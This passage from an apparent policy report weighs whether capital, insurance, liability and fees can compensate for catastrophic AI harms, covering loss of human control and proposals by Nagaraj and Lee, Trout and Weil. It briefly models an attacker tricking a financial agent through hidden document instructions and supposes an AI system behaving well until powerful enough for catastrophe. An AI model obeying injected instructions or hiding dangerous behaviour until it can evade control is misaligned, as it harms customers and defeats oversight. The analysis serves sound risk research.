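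Someone who cares only about welfare still has a reason to worry, because nobody could enforce the payments. The roofer's $10,000 a week is worth $10.4 million if it is sure to continue, but only about $7.4 million if there is a 2% chance each year that the payments will stop for good. Unlike someone with an ordinary pension, people who had lost control of the AI system could not sue if the payments stopped, and they would have no reliable way to find out whether the risk was 2% or 20%.

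### Could people recover?

Assuming that a loss of control would be permanent may seem too pessimistic, since people have rebuilt after wars and plagues. Sienicki and Sienicki separate the chance of a catastrophe from the chance of recovering afterwards. Extreme damage alone doesn't show that humanity would die out, because people live in many places and some might adapt. Anyone who predicts extinction also has to explain why efforts to survive and rebuild would fail.

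As an invented example, if a catastrophe had a 10% chance of happening and people had a 90% chance of recovering from it, the chance of a permanent disaster would be 1%. But Sienicki and Sienicki warn that prevention and recovery may depend on the same institutions and infrastructure. A catastrophe that defeated every safeguard would probably have damaged some of what people needed to rebuild. If that reduced the chance of recovery to 50%, the chance of a permanent disaster would be 5%. Estimates based on past recoveries may therefore be too optimistic. Their framework is conceptual and doesn't estimate the chance of catastrophe or recovery.

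A catastrophe need not end humanity's prospects, and preparing to recover is worthwhile, as the objection says, but recovery does not compensate the victims. In Sienicki and Sienicki's framework, humanity can recover without restoring today's institutions, as long as it keeps or regains enough capacity for a viable future. Billions of people could have died by then. The survivors could compensate one another only from what they had saved or rebuilt.

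Gradual disempowerment may involve no disaster that would prompt people to regain control. They would have to take decisions back while they were rich and comfortable, and before they had lost the means to do so.

The five conditions fail in different places depending on how long the loss of control lasts and whether anyone survives it.

| Condition | Brief | Lasting | Permanent, with rich survivors | Permanent, with extinction |
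|---|---|---|---|---|
| A living recipient | Met unless someone dies | Met for survivors only | Met | Fails |
| A finite sufficient sum | Met for repair costs, but doubtful for lost trust | Met for some financial losses, but fails for deaths | Met if only welfare counts, but may fail for those who value self-government in itself | Fails |
| A loss that has stopped growing | Met once the systems stop, except where copied data can still cause harm | Fails until people regain control | Met only if people's position stays stable | Met, but only because nobody is left to lose more |
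| A payer with means outside the loss | Met if the developer is solvent | Met only if someone with enough assets escapes the damage | Met only by the AI systems themselves | Fails |
| Working institutions to enforce payment | Met where the law gives victims a claim | Fails wherever nobody can carry out court orders | Fails, because nobody can make the AI systems keep paying | Fails |

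## Can capital, insurance or liability cover harms that money cannot repair?

Arrangements to pay for harm need to be in place before people die or lose control of their institutions. A bank holds capital against loans that have not yet gone bad, an insurer collects premiums before a fire, and the threat of a lawsuit can make a company careful before it hurts anyone. These arrangements can compensate people for a harm, and they can also make it less likely, which is useful even when no payment could repair it.

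### What bank capital does

Banks know that some borrowers will not repay. They estimate what a loan will cost them on average with a formula:

Expected loss = PD × LGD × EAD

PD, the probability of default, is the chance that the borrower stops paying. LGD, the loss given default, is the share of the debt the bank then fails to recover. EAD, the exposure at default, is the amount the borrower owes at that point. If a borrower owes $1 million and has a 2% chance of defaulting, and the bank would fail to recover 40% of the debt, the expected loss is 2% × 40% × $1 million, or $8,000. The bank can cover that loss by charging enough interest.

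A bank with 1,000 such loans expects to lose $8 million a year. But in a recession, 10% of the borrowers might default together, which would cost the bank $40 million. Capital, which is the owners' money, is meant to cover the other $32 million before depositors lose anything. The international Basel rules aim for enough capital to cover the losses in 99.9% of years.

Capital can do this because of a property that economists call cash invariance:

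ρ(X + m) = ρ(X) − m

Here X is the bank's financial position, ρ(X) is the extra capital that would make the position safe enough, and m is an amount of cash. A bank that needs $32 million and receives $5 million needs only $27 million more. This depends on money being fungible, so that the $5 million offsets $5 million of losses whichever borrower defaults.

### Capital for AI agents

A company that lets AI agents handle payments and records might want to hold something similar against the agents' mistakes. Nagaraj and Lee (2026) argue in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* that nothing similar exists for the worst mistakes. Nagaraj works at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and Lee at the Federal Reserve Board, but the paper is preliminary and gives their own views, not the Federal Reserve's.

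They begin by adapting the bank's formula. The expected harm from an agent is roughly the probability of a harmful action, times its severity, times its "blast radius", meaning how many accounts, records or dollars the action can reach. If each step carries a chance h of a harmful action, the chance of at least one in T steps is

1 − (1 − h)^T

In their example, h is normally 0.4% per step, so a 12-step session has a 4.7% chance of going wrong. If an attacker tricks the agent, for instance by hiding instructions in a document, h rises to 18% and the session's chance of going wrong rises to 91%. The same attack cuts the recoverable share of the harm from 85% to 25% and multiplies the blast radius by 2.5. Because these factors worsen together, multiplying their averages gives an expected financial loss of $838 per session, less than half the simulation's true figure of $1,775. Nagaraj and Lee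 chose these numbers to illustrate the structure of the problem and did not estimate them from real systems.

They then give three reasons why capital works for loans but may not work for agents. Losses on loans are all in dollars, so a bank can add them up and hold capital against the total. An agent might leak a customer's password, send money to the wrong place and break a privacy rule in the same session, and there is no agreed way to add those harms together.

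Capital also absorbs losses dollar for dollar, wherever they arise, but the protections around an agent don't. A company can hire people to review the agent's actions, keep backups to undo them, or limit the agent's permissions. Extra reviewers cannot make up for missing backups, and each one prevents less harm than the last. In the simulation, the first units of review each cut the 99th-percentile loss by about $4,000, and the last by about $600.

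Finally, capital only helps when money can repair the loss. If thieves have copied a hospital's patient records, a reserve fund cannot make the records private again. Nagaraj and Lee therefore conclude that a company has to prevent the actions that cause such harms.

### A theorem about prevention

Their Theorem 1.6 turns this conclusion into mathematics. Suppose a company sets a limit on expected shortfall, which is the average loss in the worst cases, here the worst 1% of sessions. It has three ways to meet the limit: reviewing actions, reversing them, or preventing some of them by making them impossible. An agent that lacks permission to send money abroad, for example, cannot be tricked into doing it. Let θ be the smallest loss that counts as catastrophic, p the chance of such a loss per session under the worst attack considered, and 1 − τ the share of sessions in the average. With no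 prevention, the expected shortfall is at least

θ × min{1, p/(1 − τ)}

If that is above the company's limit, no amount of review or reversal will be enough.

The example illustrates the proof. About 594 of every 100,000 sessions include an irreversible transfer of at least $50,000. Even if review and reversal removed every other loss, the average loss across the worst 1% (1,000 sessions) would be about $29,700, far above the company's limit of $2,500. The cheapest design that meets the limit makes about 99% of the catastrophic transfers impossible, although prevention costs more per unit than review or reversal.

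The result depends heavily on the assumption that review cannot intercept the irreversible act. If only prevention can affect the catastrophic transfers, it follows almost immediately that only prevention can bring them within the limit. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge this and add that if reviewers catch a share q of the transfers, the lower bound is multiplied by 1 − q. In their earlier simulation, reviewers block 90% of the harmful actions they examine, including catastrophic ones. At that rate, the bound would fall to about $2,970, barely above the limit. At 95%, it would fall to about $1,490, and the theorem would no longer rule out relying on review.

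Review might still not be good enough, since it left about 660 catastrophic transfers per million sessions in the simulation. But review and prevention are often hard to separate. If a bank requires a person to approve every transfer above $50,000, that person is reviewing the agent's work, and the agent also cannot make the transfer alone. Nagaraj and Lee count this kind of separate authorisation as prevention.

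A more serious problem is that Nagaraj and Lee simulate a catastrophe that money can repair. They list an irrevocable payment among the harms that capital cannot absorb, alongside stolen data and destroyed infrastructure, and their simulated catastrophe is a transfer that nobody can reverse. Money from elsewhere can still compensate for such a loss, as it did for Bybit's customers. Nagaraj and Lee themselves explain that capital works because a later inflow can make good a monetary loss.

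A company could therefore run the agent with no prevention and hold capital to cover the transfers. Under the worst attack, it would lose at least $297 per session on average, and prevention would almost certainly be cheaper. Capital is therefore expensive here, but that does not support the paper's claim that it cannot do the job.

The argument is much stronger for harms that the example leaves out, such as deaths. Even then, the survivors are better off if the developer has plenty of capital.

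### Why insurers need losses to be independent

Insurance lets many companies share a loss that would ruin one of them, as long as they don't all suffer it together. Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million claim, and charges $12,000 a year for each, collecting $120 million. If the claims are independent, it should expect about 100 a year, and the number will usually fall between 80 and 120. The year's premiums will therefore cover the year's claims nearly every time.

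Now suppose that all 10,000 customers use the same AI model. They claim only if the model fails, and each year there is a 1% chance that it fails and they all claim. The average cost is the same, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and owes $10 billion in the other.

Nagaraj and Lee find a milder version of this effect. In their simulation, a single agent needs $2,245 of capital to cover its recoverable financial losses in 99% of cases. With 256 agents that fail independently, each needs only $153, because they rarely have large losses at the same time. With 256 agents that run on the same model, each needs $782, because adding agents does not remove the risk they share.

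### What insurers will cover

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions as of May 2026. Insurers had taken some visible position on 461 of the 1,430 combinations. They claimed to cover the threat in 53% of those and excluded it in 20%. In the rest, the wording left it unclear whether the threat was covered.

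The 53% is an upper bound because Leung and colleagues had to rely mostly on what insurers publish, and counted a threat as covered if a product page named it. The actual policy might contain exceptions that the product page leaves out. The researchers declare no financial interest in any of the insurers they discuss.

The threats with the most insurance cover are fairly ordinary business risks, such as a chatbot inventing facts, infringing copyright or leaking confidential information. These resemble losses insurers already handle. They affect one customer at a time, and a contract can limit how much they cost.

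Other insurers are withdrawing cover for AI. On 1 January 2026, new standard exclusions for generative AI took effect in the United States. Verisk, which drafts policy wording for the industry, wrote them for general liability insurance, the kind most businesses buy in case they injure someone or damage property. Any insurer that uses Verisk's forms can adopt the exclusions. Leung and colleagues worry that many medium-sized firms will not realise that their ordinary policy may no longer cover harm from AI. They judge that a broader exclusion, which the insurer W. R. Berkley has filed for other kinds of liability policy, rules out 39 of the 55 threats.

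Leung and colleagues found no product that covers the total loss if one widely used AI model fails and thousands of insured companies claim together. They consider several remedies. Companies could use models from more than one supplier, which would help make their losses independent again. Insurers could also sell catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn interest but lose their money if a defined disaster happens. A hurricane bond can use wind speed as its trigger, but nobody has agreed on a trigger for AI. An outage might cause little loss, and a model could do a lot of damage while still running. A government guarantee could cover the largest losses, but they doubt that politicians will create one before a disaster forces them to.

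The largest coverage limits on offer are small compared with the damage an AI catastrophe could do. Munich Re, which has sold guarantees of AI performance since 2018, offers a limit of $50 million. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that insures and audits AI agents, offers the same limit. AIUC has estimated that an AI catastrophe could do about $100 billion in direct damage, 2,000 times either limit.

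Munich Re and AIUC both sell AI insurance, which gives them a commercial reason to draw attention to AI risks, so the $100 billion is best treated as a rough guess. But the comparison does little to promote their policies, and the gap would still be very large if the estimate were ten times too high.

### How much could insurers cover if they had to?

Insurers might offer more coverage if the law required developers to buy it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) estimates that they could cover at most about $20 billion for one company. Trout bases this on the largest policies for property damage and liability, such as those for airlines and nuclear plants, which reach the low billions of dollars. Some companies hold several, which can bring their total into the low tens of billions. Trout works for AIUC but states that AIUC did not fund the research.

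That sum would pay for a fifth of AIUC's $100 billion catastrophe scenario, and about 1% of the $2.1 trillion that a million deaths would cost at the average September 11th award. The US property and liability insurance industry has a surplus of only about $1.1 trillion, which also backs policies on homes, cars and factories whose limits Trout puts at roughly $30 trillion to $45 trillion.

Existing policies would pay far less than $20 billion. Trout expects almost all of them to exclude warlike acts, radiation and critical infrastructure failures, which are among the most likely ways for an AI disaster to become very expensive. Policies also cap the payment for each underlying mistake. If a company's cap is $5 million and one data breach leads to 50 lawsuits, the insurer pays $5 million in total.

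Raising the limits would help with destroyed buildings and lost income, but much less with irreplaceable goods, which people would often choose not to fully insure. Insurers could still help by making disasters less likely, and the nuclear industry is the main evidence that they can.

### The nuclear precedent

US law has had a special system for nuclear accidents since 1957. Each plant now buys $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, every operator has to contribute up to about $160 million for each of its reactors, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. If the costs exceed that total, Congress has to decide what to do.

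Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, recommends a similar system for the developers of the most advanced AI models. It would apply to events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. The developer's liability would be strict, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. It would also be exclusive, so victims could not sue the developer's customers or suppliers instead. Liability would be capped well above what the developer could pay by itself, and compulsory insurance would cover the difference.

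A cap on liability helps developers less than it seems to because, as Trout points out, bankruptcy already limits what they can pay. Without a cap, insurers would charge prohibitive premiums. He also suspects that a cap much higher than $200 billion would lead developers to build less without making them more careful. Accepting a cap may be sensible if the alternative is no insurance, but victims would still bear all losses above it unless the government stepped in.

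Trout puts more weight on what nuclear insurers do before an accident. Reactor disasters are so rare that insurers can learn little about future claims from past ones. They therefore study how an accident could happen, send engineers to inspect the plants, and give the operators recommendations. Insurers had to pool their money to offer enough liability cover, so they formed a single organisation, American Nuclear Insurers. An insurer with no competitors can pay for safety research without worrying that a rival will use it for free. A separate insurer, owned by the electricity companies, requires its members to join the industry's safety institute. When one company ignored the institute's warnings, the institute took them to the company's board, and the chief executive and chief operating officer both lost their jobs.

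Insurers don't always behave this way. Trout also reports cases in which they charged too little to win customers, or encouraged policyholders to comply only superficially and hide information. Insurance can even make accidents more likely, because a company that no longer bears a loss has less reason to avoid it, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout proposes a narrow requirement to insure against catastrophes, ideally through one specialised mutual, an insurer that its policyholders own. Trout works for an insurance company and might be expected to favour compulsory insurance, but the AI developers would own the mutual.

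The U.S. nuclear compensation system has never had to cover a worst-case accident. Insurers paid about $71 million after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The operator of Japan's Fukushima plant, where three reactors melted down in 2011, has had to pay more than ¥10 trillion (over $60 billion) in compensation, with a great deal of government help. The American fund could not have covered that amount. AI systems may also be harder to inspect than reactors, which stay in one place and cannot copy themselves.

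### Developers who could not pay

A developer that could never pay for a disaster has too little reason to prevent it. Suppose a company with $10 billion in assets runs a 1% risk of causing $100 billion of damage. On average, the risk costs society $1 billion, but it costs the company's owners only $100 million because the company can't lose more than its $10 billion. The owners would therefore refuse to spend $200 million to remove the risk, even though doing so would prevent $1 billion in expected damage.

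Compulsory insurance narrows this gap. If the company had to buy $20 billion of cover on top of its own assets, a fair premium would be 1% of that, or $200 million a year. Removing the risk would then save the company $300 million on average. Its insurer would also have a reason to demand the precaution.

Trout asked which developers a $20 billion judgment would bankrupt. Using figures from mid-2025, he thought that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay, that many startups could not, and that OpenAI and Anthropic would need investors willing to put in more money after a disaster. Those figures are badly out of date. Investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion in March 2025, but in September 2026 Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that it was seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

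The richest developers can therefore probably survive a $20 billion judgment. But Trout chose that figure because insurers could cover it. A catastrophe could cost far more, and could also wipe out much of the developer's value.

Trout once thought developers take too little care mainly because they can't pay for the harm they might cause, but to his own surprise he changed his mind. He guesses that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would not behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. They believe they are in a race whose winner may shape the future of humanity, and losing it probably worries them more than a lawsuit. An intuition about two people is weak evidence, but if it's right, ensuring that developers can pay for disasters will not be enough to make them careful.

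### Weil's proposal

In 2024, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that courts use punitive damages to charge AI developers for disasters that have not happened. Courts add these damages to ordinary compensation, normally only when the conduct was malicious or reckless. Weil would also allow them when an AI system causes a harm that money can compensate, but in a way that could easily have led to a harm that money cannot compensate.

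Suppose an AI system brings a 1-in-100,000 chance each year of a disaster that kills a million people. At $10 million per life, the disaster would cost $10 trillion, so the risk costs $100 million a year on average. No court could collect $10 trillion from the developer. But suppose the same weakness in the system also brings a 5% chance each year of a small accident that does $20 million of damage. The developer can pay for that. To charge it for the whole risk, a court has to set the punitive damages P so that

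5% × P = $100 million

This gives P = $2 billion, on top of the $20 million in ordinary compensation.

The table shows how much two precautions would save the developer each year. One halves the risk of both the small accidents and the disaster, while the other prevents nine-tenths of the small accidents but does nothing about the disaster.

| Precaution | Average cost of the disaster risk | Expected ordinary damages | Expected damages with the extra $2 billion |
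|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 million | $1 million | $101 million |
| Halves both risks | $50 million | $0.5 million | $50.5 million |
| Stops only small accidents | $100 million | $0.1 million | $10.1 million |

If halving both risks costs $30 million a year, a developer that faces only ordinary damages will not do it, because it would reduce those damages by only $0.5 million. With punitive damages, the developer would save $50.5 million, so the precaution is worth the cost.

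The last row shows a weakness in the proposal. A developer could save even more by suppressing small accidents, which would leave the disaster just as likely and remove warnings people might have learned from. A court that noticed could raise the award, but with small accidents down to 0.5% a year, it would have to award $20 billion for each one, more than some developers could pay.

Weil replies that courts should reserve the largest awards for accidents whose prevention would also have reduced the risk of disaster. A developer would then gain little by suppressing other kinds of accidents. This is right in principle but would be hard for a jury to apply. The jury would have to decide how likely a disaster was and which precautions would have made it less likely, and AI researchers disagree about both.

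The proposal also depends on smaller, related accidents happening first. Trout doubts that courts will find many harms that are clearly related to an uninsurable disaster. Courts can make up for the rarity of such accidents by increasing the award for each one. But if an AI system behaves well until it is powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, there may be no earlier accident to sue over. Weil accepts that his approach relies on earlier, smaller harms, and he does not offer liability as a substitute for all other regulation. He also wants compulsory insurance, which would give insurers a financial reason to assess the risk before any accident. To limit moral hazard, he proposes that the insurance pay only after the developer has used up its own assets.

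Trout also objects that the $2 billion award is 100 times the compensation, while the US Supreme Court has held that few punitive awards of ten times or more are constitutional. He also thinks the awards would vary so much from case to case that developers might find it safer to invest in good lawyers than in good engineers.

### A fee instead of a lawsuit

Trout would rather have developers pay for the risk in advance. Under his 2024 proposal, the US government would charge a fee each time a company trained a very large model. If the model carried the same 1-in-100,000 chance of a $10 trillion disaster, the fee would be about $100 million. The developer would pay it whether or not anything went wrong, so the government would not have to wait for a small accident before charging it. The developer could lower later fees by convincing experts that its models had become safer.

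To estimate the risk, Trout would have the government regularly survey experts, including those who work for the developers. Because developers have a reason to understate the danger, he would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method in which each expert gives an answer and also predicts how the others will answer. The government pays more for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. In theory, experts do best by answering honestly as long as they expect most others to do the same. Trout also suggests leaving out answers from a developer's own experts when calculating its fee.

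This method is more careful than setting fees by a crude formula. The US government once charged nuclear operators for extra cover according to each plant's maximum power output, which gave them no reason to run a plant more safely once they had built it. But the method rewards experts for being honest, and they can all be honest and still be wrong. If they put the risk at 1 in 1 million when it was really 1 in 1,000, the fee would be a thousandth of what it should be.

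Trout would spend part of the fees on safety research. The funding formula favours projects that several developers are willing to support, so research that helps everybody would receive more than research that helps only one company. The government would take the square root of each developer's contribution, add the roots and square the sum to set the project's total funding. A project that gets $100 million from one developer would receive no subsidy, but a project that gets $25 million from each of four developers would receive another $300 million from the government, for a total of $400 million.

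### Deterring a harm and repairing it

Weil's and Trout's proposals are both meant to deter developers from taking risks, and neither provides much for the victims of a disaster. Weil's $2 billion would normally go to the people hurt in the small accident, who would already have received full compensation for their $20 million loss. Trout's fees would go to research and other public programmes, and a century of them would cover only 0.1% of the disaster's cost.

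A punitive award or a fee can be a fully effective deterrent even if the money goes to someone who does not need it, because it works by making the developer expect to pay. But the size of the award does not indicate how well off the victims of the disaster would be. If the disaster happened anyway, the people hurt in an earlier accident might have $2 billion, while the families of a million dead would have to share whatever the developer and its insurers had left.
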